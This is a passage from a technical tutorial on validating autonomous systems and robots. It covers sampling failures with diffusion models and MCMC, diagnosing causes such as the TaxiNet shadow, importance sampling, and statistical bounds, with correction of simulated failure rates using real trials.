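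Even a correct ranking would leave out severity. On the farm track, the method would return the gentle touch on mud and miss the rarer collision. According to Lipkis and Agogino, with enough training the best solutions all become minor variations of a single failure. It is sensible for an engineer to examine the most likely failure first, but that failure is a poor guide to which repair would prevent the most harm. Choosing that repair requires a sample of many failures, drawn in proportion to their probability.

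## Collecting different failures and diagnosing them

An engineer who has seen only the gentle touch on mud would fit better tyres to the farm robot, and one who has seen only the long delay on wet ground would work on the camera. A sample that shows both problems in their true proportions has to come from the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to the scenarios that fail:

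$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \text{ violates the safety property}\}\; p(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Safe scenarios get a probability of zero, and dividing the other probabilities by the failure probability makes them add up to 1. On the track, the medium delay on mud accounts for 69% of failures (45 of every 65), the long delay on wet ground for 23% and the long delay on mud for 8%. A sample of a hundred failures would show roughly this mix, even if nobody had considered tyres or cameras as possible causes beforehand.

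### Random sampling and random walks

The simplest way to draw from the failure distribution is *rejection sampling*, which simulates random runs from the disturbance model and keeps only the failures. This guarantees that the failures follow the right distribution, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. A hundred failures on the farm track would take about 15,400 runs. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated moon lander that missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Collecting about a thousand failures took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

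*Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts from a known failure and takes a random walk among failures. At each step, the program changes the current scenario $x$ slightly to get $x'$ and simulates it. If $x'$ is safe, the program stays where it is. If $x'$ fails, the program moves there with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right).$$

If each change is as likely as its reverse, the share of time a long walk spends at each failure approaches that failure's probability in the failure distribution. The unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$ cancels out of the ratio.

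On the track, when a walk changes one variable at a time, a proposed move from the medium to the long delay on mud is accepted only one time in nine, because the long delay is nine times rarer. The walk must make this move to reach the long delay on wet ground, because the medium delay on wet ground is safe. With many variables, a wide region of safe scenarios can separate two types of failure, and a walk that starts among one type may never reach the other.

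Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, ran 10 to 30 walks from different starting points. They used derivatives from a differentiable simulator to take longer steps, and blurred the border between safe and failing runs so that near misses could guide the walks. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, 78% of their samples were collisions, compared with 0.05% of random runs. The walks found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, while the two comparison methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise.

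A high share of failures doesn't show that different failures appear in the right proportions. In a test with a balancing pendulum, random sampling found 30 failures, which are exact draws from the failure distribution. Those failures had an average log-likelihood of −18.4, compared with −24.7 for the walks, so the walks probably over-represented unlikely failures.

### Training a generator on failures

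A *diffusion model* can learn to produce failing scenarios directly. Image generators use the same technique, but here the model generates a list of disturbances instead of pixels. Training takes known examples and adds noise in many small steps,

$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\; x_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\; z,$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\beta_k$ sets the amount at step $k$. A neural network learns to undo each step. Afterwards it can start from pure noise and work backwards to a new example. The difficulty is that the network needs failures to learn from, and failures are what the tester lacks.

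Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, got around this by training in stages. Their system under test was a simple rule-based driver that enters a four-way junction from the south, while another car arrives from the south, north, west or east. The disturbances were errors in the other car's measured position and velocity, four numbers at each of 23 time steps. A failure was a collision. The training went as follows:

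1. Draw sensor errors from the disturbance model, simulate them, and train the diffusion model on the results, labelled with how close the cars came.
2. Set a cutoff distance so that a tenth of the runs came closer than this.
3. Ask the diffusion model for sensor errors that would bring the cars closer than the cutoff, and simulate them.
4. Reset the cutoff to match the closest tenth of the new runs, and retrain on all stored runs below it.
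5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cutoff reaches zero or stops falling.

In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a separate model for each direction. They explain that a single model was soon training mostly on failures from the north, where collisions are most common, and neglected the other directions. A model for one direction could likewise neglect some of that direction's failures, since the published procedure doesn't weight the stored runs by their probability. Its results therefore need to be checked against failures found by random sampling.

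### Density and coverage

The study made this check with two scores from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Take $N$ true failures $X_i$ from random sampling and $M$ generated ones $Y_j$. Around each true failure, draw a ball $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures. Then

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{Y_j \in B_i\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{some } Y_j \in B_i\}.$$

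Density is high when the generated failures lie where true failures are common. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated one nearby. For a perfect generator, the expected density is 1, and the expected coverage with $k = 5$ and large samples of equal size is about 0.97.

Suppose random sampling finds four failures on mud, with delays of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.90 s, and a generator produces two, at 0.51 and 0.53 s. With $k = 1$, each generated failure lies in two balls, so the density is 2. The coverage is 75% because neither generated failure lies in the ball around 0.90 s. That ball is very wide because the failure is isolated, so a generated failure at 0.70 s would raise the coverage to 100%. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) criticises density because it can exceed 1 and is sensitive to such outliers, and proposes limiting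 the size of the balls.

To obtain the true failures, Wang and colleagues simulated 771 million random runs on a computer cluster over three weeks and found 5,020 collisions. They also compared the diffusion model with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the worst runs and draws new runs from it. The table gives the cross-entropy results in brackets.

| Other car comes from | Random runs per collision | Generated runs that collide | Density | Coverage |
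|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 688,000 | 21.3% (none) | 0.90 (–) | 0.80 (–) |
| North | 1,320 | 0.5% (1.3%) | 0.96 (0.67) | 0.90 (0.48) |
| West | 46,200 | 0.9% (0.7%) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.43 (0.24) |
| East | 10,800 | 1.6% (1.4%) | 0.89 (0.64) | 0.78 (0.38) |

The diffusion model matched the true failures better in every direction. In the south, where the collisions were scattered widely, the bell curve produced none. But outside the south, more than 98% of the diffusion model's runs were safe, so a tester still has to simulate each one and discard most. The benefit also depends on how rare failures are. A generated run was about 147,000 times as likely to collide as a random one in the south, but only about six times as likely in the north. Training the north model took 90 hours on one graphics card, whereas the cluster, at its average speed, needed under two hours for the random runs from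 the north.

In the south, the model missed a few rare collisions with unusual sideways movement. The paper attributes these to abnormal steering after the impact, so they probably matter little. The gap in the west is more serious, since more than half of the true failures had no generated failure nearby. The random sample contains about a thousand true failures per direction, so it could easily have missed a kind that makes up less than 0.3% of them, and neither score would show this. Coverage also requires only one generated failure near each true one, so it can be high even if the model generates the different kinds of failure in the wrong proportions.

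Still, these scores help detect when a method keeps finding the same failure, which a simple count of failures would miss. Delecki and colleagues compared a diffusion model with adaptive stress testing on the moon lander. In adaptive stress testing, the adversary's runs failed 91% of the time but covered only 3% of the true failures, because it had learned to repeat one of them. The diffusion model's runs failed 67% of the time and covered 88% of the true failures.

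### From a failing run to its cause

Once the tester has a varied set of failures, diagnosis can proceed in seven steps:

1. Replay the run with the same seed, several times if the system is non-deterministic.
2. Rule out a fault in the simulator or the set-up.
3. Remove disturbances one at a time, and leave each one out if the robot still fails without it.
4. Judge whether a competent robot could have avoided the failure.
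5. Group the failures that look alike.
6. Form a hypothesis about the cause, and test it by changing only that.
7. Stage the failure on the real robot where this is safe.

When a policy fails every test, the set-up may be at fault. GR00T N1.6, one of the AI policies that failed every test scenario in *ROBOGATE*, succeeded in 97.65% of its runs in another simulator. *ROBOGATE* concludes that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industrial work. That may be true, but the two simulators also used different tasks, and a set-up error, such as mismatched units in the arm commands, could produce the same gap. An engineer should first check that the policy can do one of its familiar tasks in the new simulator.

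If the failure first happened on a real robot, the engineer can rebuild the scene in simulation and repeat the action, as Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) do in *Fail2Progress*. If the simulated action ends the same way, they conclude that the robot predicted the result wrongly. If not, they attribute the failure to the gap between simulation and reality.

Simplifying a failed run shows which disturbances matter. Suppose the farm robot fails with a detection delay of 0.9 s on mud, in a crosswind, beside a parked trailer. It still fails without the wind and the trailer. It stops with 0.2 m to spare on dry ground, and with 0.1 m to spare on mud with the short delay, so the failure requires both poor ground and slow detection. Simplifying a run requires a record of each disturbance, not just the random seed, because changing the seed changes all of them at once.

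An engineer can set aside some failures by asking what the robot could have done. In the pedestrian simulation, some collisions happened because the pedestrian walked into the car after it had stopped. Better braking would not have prevented these, although the designers may still want to discuss who is to blame.

The groups should reflect causes where possible. *ROBOGATE* sorts the failures of the Franka arm by outcome: 38% ran out of time, 27% dropped the object, 20% hit something and 15% missed the grasp. These categories describe what went wrong but not why. For the moon lander, a statistical summary of the 400 disturbance values in each run was more informative. The failures formed two clusters, which suggested that constant errors in measured position and tilt were making the lander drift to one side or the other.

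### A taxiing aircraft and its shadow

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied most of these steps to one failure in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers. The aircraft starts up to 8 m from the centreline and has to come within 1.5 m of it in ten seconds and stay there. In a flight simulator, it did this in only 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9% it left the runway.

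The team plotted the safety margin against each variable and found three groups of failures. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and about 1,450 m down the runway, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the light was good. When the team compared the images, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moves into view shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud.

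They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day. Performance fluctuated strongly all afternoon, but the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They then reran the failures they had found, giving the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures were avoidable and the network's estimates had caused them.

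The team also repeated its experiments with a copy of TaxiNet that it had trained itself and got similar results. A quirk of one computer or one training run is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the simulator could still draw shadows unrealistically. The study includes no test on a real aircraft. A safe test would be to photograph the shadow from the wing of a parked aircraft at different times of day and feed the pictures to the network.

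### Repair and retesting

After a repair, the engineer should replay the old failures, but passing them is weak evidence of safety. On the farm track, all 65 failures in 10,000 runs happen on wet ground or mud. Suppose the engineer retrains the software on these failures and it learns to slow to 1 m/s on such ground, so all 65 runs now pass. If the retraining also lengthens the longest delay on dry ground from 0.9 to 1.1 s, the robot stops 20 cm too close in 80 other runs, making it less safe than before. Only new runs from the disturbance model would reveal this. Once the engineer has used those runs to choose the next repair, the final test needs a new set.

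Fremont and colleagues retested each repaired version of TaxiNet on new random runs. They trained the three new networks in the table on sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original training set.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread mix of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
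| Extra weight on the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on the varied images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, including the shadow problem. The network trained with extra images of the crossing did better at the crossing, but worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway. In a further experiment, the team continued training the network that had scored 82%, using 20% more images. More varied images raised its score to 85%, images from a learned failure distribution left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. A set of failures is therefore useful for diagnosis, but it can be a poor training set unless the engineer mixes in enough ordinary conditions.

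*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) alternates between searching for failures and repairing the policy, because old failures may no longer apply once the policy changes. In tests on 1,000 new random situations, its repaired policies generally failed less often than policies trained against the worst cases. In a simulated driving task, though, one repaired policy avoided failure by giving up a risky overtaking manoeuvre, so a tester should check that a repaired robot still does its job.

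They also tried a driving policy on a one-tenth-scale car. The failures predicted in simulation occurred on the real car, and the repaired policy was five times safer in 20 randomly chosen situations. This is encouraging because the repair used only simulated failures, but with so few situations, one more failure would change the ratio a lot.

Larger numbers are available only from simulation. In their planning study, Wang and colleagues gave the car at the junction a fast version of the diffusion model, which generates possible collisions as the car drives so that it can avoid them. The car had 11 collisions in 130,000 new runs, compared with 29 for the original driver in as many runs. It didn't reduce collisions by taking longer, although both drivers missed the study's time limit in about 86% of their runs. The other car followed the same driving rules as in training, so the result doesn't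 cover drivers who behave differently.

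## Estimating how often the robot will fail

After a repair, an engineer needs to know how often the robot still fails, which a directed search doesn't measure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random runs found none. As in the aircraft tests, however, the share of failing runs is not a failure probability, because it depends largely on how strongly the search favored failures. To estimate that probability, the tester has to draw the runs from the disturbance model or, as the certification company DNV recommends in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, sample risky scenarios more often and correct for the oversampling.

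### Counting failures in random runs

*Monte Carlo* estimation simulates $N$ runs from the disturbance model and takes the share that fails. If the true failure probability is $p$, the standard error of this share, relative to $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Suppose the ground on the farm track is always wet, so the robot brakes at 2 m/s², and the reaction delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 s. The chance that the delay exceeds $t$ seconds is $e^{-10t}$. The margin is $1.5 - 2t$, so the robot fails when the delay exceeds 0.75 s, which has a probability of $e^{-7.5} \approx 0.00055$. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 180,000 runs, of which about 100 fail. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ with the same precision takes about $10^{r+2}$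 runs.

The error has to be small relative to the failure probability. *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006) calculates that 23,026 runs guarantee an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence. That is adequate for the paper's cruise-control example, where 3.6% of situations were dangerous. But on the track, one percentage point is 18 times the failure probability.

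Often a test produces no failures at all. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all safe is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 safe runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.3%. The true probability on the track is less than a fifth of that, and a test of 1,000 runs would find no failures 58% of the time. A tester would need three billion safe runs to support a claim of one failure in a billion runs.

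The rule assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A tester who keeps adding runs until the bound looks acceptable needs a slightly wider bound that holds no matter when they stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such a bound for ordinary software and combines it with proofs. If a proof covers everything except a region with probability $w$, the tester samples only inside that region and needs $w$ times as many safe runs as without the proof.

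The same idea applies to the farm robot. The hand proof in the opening example rules out failures for delays of up to 0.6 s at this braking, so only longer delays need to be simulated. These have a probability of 0.0025, and about 22% of runs with them fail. About 350 such runs are therefore enough to estimate the failure probability with a 10% error, instead of 180,000 ordinary runs. However, if the proof doesn't hold for the real robot, the estimate misses every failure with a shorter delay.

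### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws scenarios from a different distribution $q(x)$, called the *proposal*, in which failures are more common. To correct for this, it multiplies and divides by $q(x)$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $N$ such runs:

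$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the proposal distribution makes a scenario a hundred times as common as it is in real operation, each failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure.

On the track, the tester could draw delays with a mean of 0.75 s instead of 0.1 s. The weight is then $7.5\,e^{-8.67t}$, so a failure with a delay of 0.8 s counts as 0.0073 and one with a delay of 1.2 s as 0.0002. About 37% of the runs fail, but the weighted average is still 0.00055. The relative standard error is

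$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)^2\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\big]}{P_{\text{fail}}^2} - 1\right)}.$$

For this proposal, the fraction inside the brackets is 10.9, so a 10% error takes about 1,000 runs. The table compares several proposals.

| Mean delay in the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (ordinary runs) | 0.055% | 180,000 |
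| 0.3 s | 8% | 2,100 |
| 0.75 s | 37% | 1,000 |
| 5 s | 86% | 2,800 |

A proposal that produces more failures isn't always better. If the proposal's mean delay is 5 s, most failures have delays of several seconds, which almost never happen in operation and add very little to the estimate. The ideal proposal is the failure distribution. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact value, but calculating the weight requires already knowing that probability.

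The proposal must also be able to produce every failure that the disturbance model can. Suppose the tester draws delays uniformly between 0.75 and 0.85 s. Every run fails and the weights are similar, so the estimate looks precise, but it is 37% too low because the proposal never produces the failures with delays above 0.85 s.

The speed-up depends heavily on how rare failures are. If the robot failed only with delays above 1.5 s, ordinary sampling would need about 330 million runs, while a proposal with a mean of 1.5 s would need about 2,000. The same method's speed-up would rise from about 180 to more than 160,000, so speed-ups reported for different robots are weak evidence of which method is better.

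### Learning where to sample

With one variable and a formula for the margin, choosing a proposal is easy. With many variables, the *cross-entropy method* can learn one in rounds:

1. Simulate runs from the current proposal.
2. Keep the runs with the lowest margins, for example the worst tenth.
3. Fit a new proposal to them, weighting each run by $p(x)/q(x)$.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the runs fail, then fit the proposal to the failures.

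On the track, the first round starts with a mean delay of 0.1 s. The worst tenth of the runs have delays above 0.23 s, and their average, 0.33 s, becomes the new mean. In the second round, just over a tenth of the runs fail. The weighted average delay of these failures is about 0.85 s, and a proposal with this mean again needs about 1,000 runs for a 10% error.

A single bell curve can't represent two separate kinds of failure well. It may settle on one kind or stretch across the safe region between them, and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable in such cases. In 2006, Gietelink and colleagues used a more flexible proposal distribution that placed a small bump of probability around each failing run from the previous round.

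Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, use a mixture of several bell curves as the proposal, and separate finding the failures from fitting the mixture to them. They also restrict the final mixture so that the variance of the estimate is finite. Without this restriction, a few very large weights can make the standard error meaningless. They note that finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of runs.

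*Multilevel splitting* avoids fitting a proposal. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events, using a falling series of margins:

$$P(\rho < 0) = P(\rho < 1)\; P(\rho < 0.5 \mid \rho < 1)\; P(\rho < 0 \mid \rho < 0.5).$$

On the track, the three margins correspond to delays of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 s. Each factor is 0.082, so their product is 0.00055. The program simulates a population of runs and discards those with a margin above 1 m. It copies the remaining runs to restore the population, then varies each copy with a short random walk that keeps the margin below 1 m. The share of these runs with a margin below 0.5 m gives the next factor. Reaching a 10% error would take about 10,000 runs in total if all the runs were independent, but the copies resemble each other, so it takes more.

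That is more than importance sampling needs here, but splitting works better with many variables because it doesn't require choosing the shape of a proposal distribution. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) splits up rare network faults in a similar way. Splitting needs a margin that falls gradually before a failure, so it doesn't suit a margin based on contact force alone.

### Estimating from a surrogate

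If each run is slow, a surrogate can predict the results of scenarios that the tester hasn't simulated. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft approaches. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure when the network didn't detect the runway. In each round, they simulated one scenario where the surrogate was uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one in the predicted failure region.

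Of the 999 runs, 571 (57%) failed, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.58%, so ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures.

Moss and colleagues also tested each of the three ways of choosing scenarios on its own, using an artificial problem with two failure regions and a known answer. With 90 runs each, sampling only the predicted failure region gave the most failures (71% of runs), but the estimate was off by 22%. Choosing only scenarios near the boundary gave an error of 94%, because without exploration the search can stay in one failure region. Combining all three produced fewer failures than sampling the predicted failure region alone, but reduced the error to 4%.

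The runway estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points, so if the surrogate is wrong about a region, the estimate is wrong too. The estimate stabilized after about 400 runs, but the value it reached may have been wrong. Checking it to within 10% would have taken about 17,000 ordinary runs.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a safer method that uses the surrogate only to help choose the proposal. The tester simulates new runs from that proposal with the full model and weights the results to estimate the failure probability. A poor surrogate makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the proposal can produce every failure.

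### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

A driving scenario contains many decisions by other road users, and its weight is the product of their likelihood ratios. If each of twenty decisions is either half or twice as likely under the proposal as in normal traffic, the weight can range from about a millionth to about a million. One remedy is to change the probabilities of only the few decisions that matter.

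*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to do this. The other cars followed a model of normal driving most of the time, and a neural network chose when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre. The network's reward was based on the variance of the final estimate, not on the number of crashes. Training used only the critical moments, because most moments on the road carry no information about crashes. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

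On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre runs with the trained traffic and in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs with normal traffic. The unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted rate matched the rate in normal traffic to within the precision of the test. The table shows the number of test runs needed to reduce the half-width of the confidence interval to 30% of the estimate.

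| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

These counts leave out the simulation used for training. A developer can use the same training for several versions of a car, since the highway traffic also gave a speed-up of about 1,000 times for a second driving program without retraining. Overall, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with their model of normal traffic.

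In one of their experiments, the traffic learned from runs generated by its own current behaviour. Crashes became more common during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this underestimate by collecting the training runs with a fixed behaviour that kept exploring.

Weighted runs can also show how often *severe* failures occur. Feng and colleagues compared the crash types and impact speed differences from such runs with those in normal traffic. On the farm track, the robot is still moving when it reaches the person if the delay exceeds 1 s, which has a probability of 0.000045. The same 1,000 weighted runs estimate this probability with an error of about 12%, whereas ordinary sampling would need more than a million runs to match that accuracy.

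Later work uses the idea for training as well as testing. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving study in which Feng and others trained a specialist policy on critical moments and let it take over when the risk was high. The paper extends this approach to a four-legged robot and robot arms. A small network predicts which scenarios are risky, and the tester samples these more often. In about 120,000 simulated runs over varied terrain, the original walking policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 failures expected in the same number of ordinary runs. The weighted failure probability was 0.036% for the original policy and 0.015% for the improved one.

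The same risk network selects both the training and test scenarios and determines when the specialist takes over. If it wrongly rates a type of terrain as safe, the robot gets little practice there and is rarely tested there. Because a small share of the test scenarios is sampled uniformly, such terrain can still appear, but failures there will be rare in the test and each will carry a large weight in the estimate.

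Adversaries from adaptive stress testing can also serve as proposals. Lipkis and Agogino build a proposal from a learned failure policy and weight the runs in the usual way. They also warn that common ways of speeding up tests introduce experts' biases and make the tests less independent.

### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

The standard error of a weighted estimate comes from the same runs as the estimate, so it can be too small if those runs missed something important. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds for any fixed number of independent runs. They begin with a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a risky distribution $s(x)$ and the rest from the disturbance model:

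$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x).$$

No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. If half the runs come from the disturbance model, for example, no run counts more than twice. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure probability is at most

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results, with safe runs counted as zero.

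In one example, a drone had to stay within a range of heights. A million runs sampled from the mixture gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 1.43% from a million ordinary runs. The true rate was about 1.37%. The region that the surrogate marked as risky missed some of the failures, but the bound remained valid because the mixture could still produce them.

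The guarantee takes many runs when failures are much rarer. On the farm track, suppose a tester wants 95% confidence and simulates 10,000 runs, half with the usual delays and half with a mean delay of 0.75 s. The last term alone is then 0.0017, three times the failure probability. Ordinary sampling would give a tighter upper bound, about 0.0011, from 10,000 runs with the expected five or six failures. The weighted bound becomes tighter only after somewhat more than 200,000 runs. Importance sampling can give a good estimate with far fewer runs than it needs for a good guarantee of this kind.

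### When the proposal neglects a kind of failure

Now suppose that 1% of the runs take place on mud, which halves the braking to 1 m/s². The robot then fails whenever the delay exceeds 0.25 s, which has a probability of 0.082. The failure probability becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.00055 + 0.01 \times 0.082 \approx 0.0014.$$

Mud is rare, but it causes 60% of the failures. If the tester keeps the old proposal, which lengthens the delays but leaves mud at 1%, a thousand runs will include about seven failures on mud. A single mud failure with a delay just above 0.25 s adds 0.00086 to the estimate, more than all the failures on wet ground combined. The relative error rises from 10% to 45%.

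A smaller test can hide the problem completely, because 200 runs have a 24% chance of including no failure on mud. The estimate would then be about 0.00055, with an apparent error of about 22%, and the data would contain no sign that it was too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a proposal that gives too little probability to some rare outputs leads to extreme weights or a collapsed estimate.

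Several checks can help to detect such problems. The *effective sample size* is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of runs when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one run dominates. For a failure probability, it is most informative to include only the failing runs. On the track without mud, 1,000 runs contain about 370 failures with an effective sample size of about 90. With mud and the old proposal, it drops to about 5.

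He and colleagues report this figure, calculated over all runs, for a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. Their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of 12.4. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) before training to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%) after it. They call these estimates imprecise, and the intervals can't account for any kind of failure that didn't occur in the 50 trials.

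The tester should also check the largest weight among the failures. If one run supplies a large part of the estimate, it is worth replaying that run and sampling more scenarios like it. In this example, that would lead the tester to the failures on mud. A proposal that puts half the runs on mud, with a mean delay of 0.25 s there and 0.75 s elsewhere, needs only about 560 runs for a 10% error.

Engineers can check whether the procedure keeps finding the same failures by repeating all of it, including learning the proposal, from different starting points. They can also compare estimates from different kinds of proposals, such as one learned by the cross-entropy method and one based on their knowledge of the robot. If the estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one of the proposals has missed some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the proposals may all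 have missed the same failures.

### When the model leaves the condition out

None of these checks can detect that the disturbance model leaves out mud. A million weighted runs would give 0.00055 with a relative error of 0.3%, a large effective sample size and no dominant weight. The estimates from every restart and every proposal would agree, but the true failure probability would be about 2.5 times as high. An error in the simulated braking could make the estimate similarly wrong, and finding it takes real trials.

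The failure probability that Moss and colleagues estimate for their runway detector also depends largely on the assumed distribution of approach angles and distances, which they recommend learning from flight data. Where such data are scarce, a tester can at least recalculate the estimate under different assumptions. On the track, each additional percentage point of mud adds about 0.0008 to the failure probability, so if mud could make up 0% to 3% of the runs, the probability is between 0.00055 and 0.003. Reporting that range is more honest than giving one number with a 10% error. A week spent recording the state of the track would probably narrow the range more than another million simulated runs.

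## Correcting simulated results with real trials

Better records of the track improve the disturbance model, but a simulated failure rate is still wrong if the simulator models the robot's brakes or camera inaccurately. Testers can correct for such errors using the same paired trials that reveal them. If the real robot succeeds 8 percentage points less often than the simulated one across a random sample of situations, the tester can subtract 8 points from the simulated success rate.

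### Adding the average difference

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called SureSim. It uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. In astronomy, for example, people classify a few galaxies by eye and a computer-vision model classifies the rest. SureSim treats real trials as the measurements and simulated runs as the predictions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for fine manipulation, uses the same technique.

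For a random scenario, let $R$ be the outcome on the real robot and $S$ the outcome in simulation, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[S] + \mathbb{E}[R - S],$$

however inaccurate the simulator is. The tester estimates the first term from $N$ simulated runs and the second from $n$ pairs:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - S_i).$$

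Suppose a robot arm that puts fruit in a crate succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester draws 60 more scenarios at random and runs each one both in simulation and on the real arm.

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 37 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 3 | 12 |

The difference $R - S$ is −1 in 8 pairs, +1 in 3 pairs and 0 in the rest, so its average is −5/60, or about −0.08. The corrected success rate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

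The real trials alone give a success rate of 40/60, or 0.67. The corrected estimate is lower because the 60 scenarios happened to be a little easy: the simulated arm succeeded in 75% of them, compared with 70% overall. The simulator overestimates the success rate, but it still helps show how typical the real trials were.

If the pairs and the other simulated runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is

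$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-S)}{n}.$$

The first term is negligible here. The second gives a 95% interval of about ±0.11, compared with ±0.12 for the real trials alone. Matching this precision without the simulator would take about 75 real trials, so the simulator saves 15.

### When the correction helps

The variance of the difference depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated outcomes of the same scenario. If both outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, then

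$$\mathrm{Var}(R-S) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

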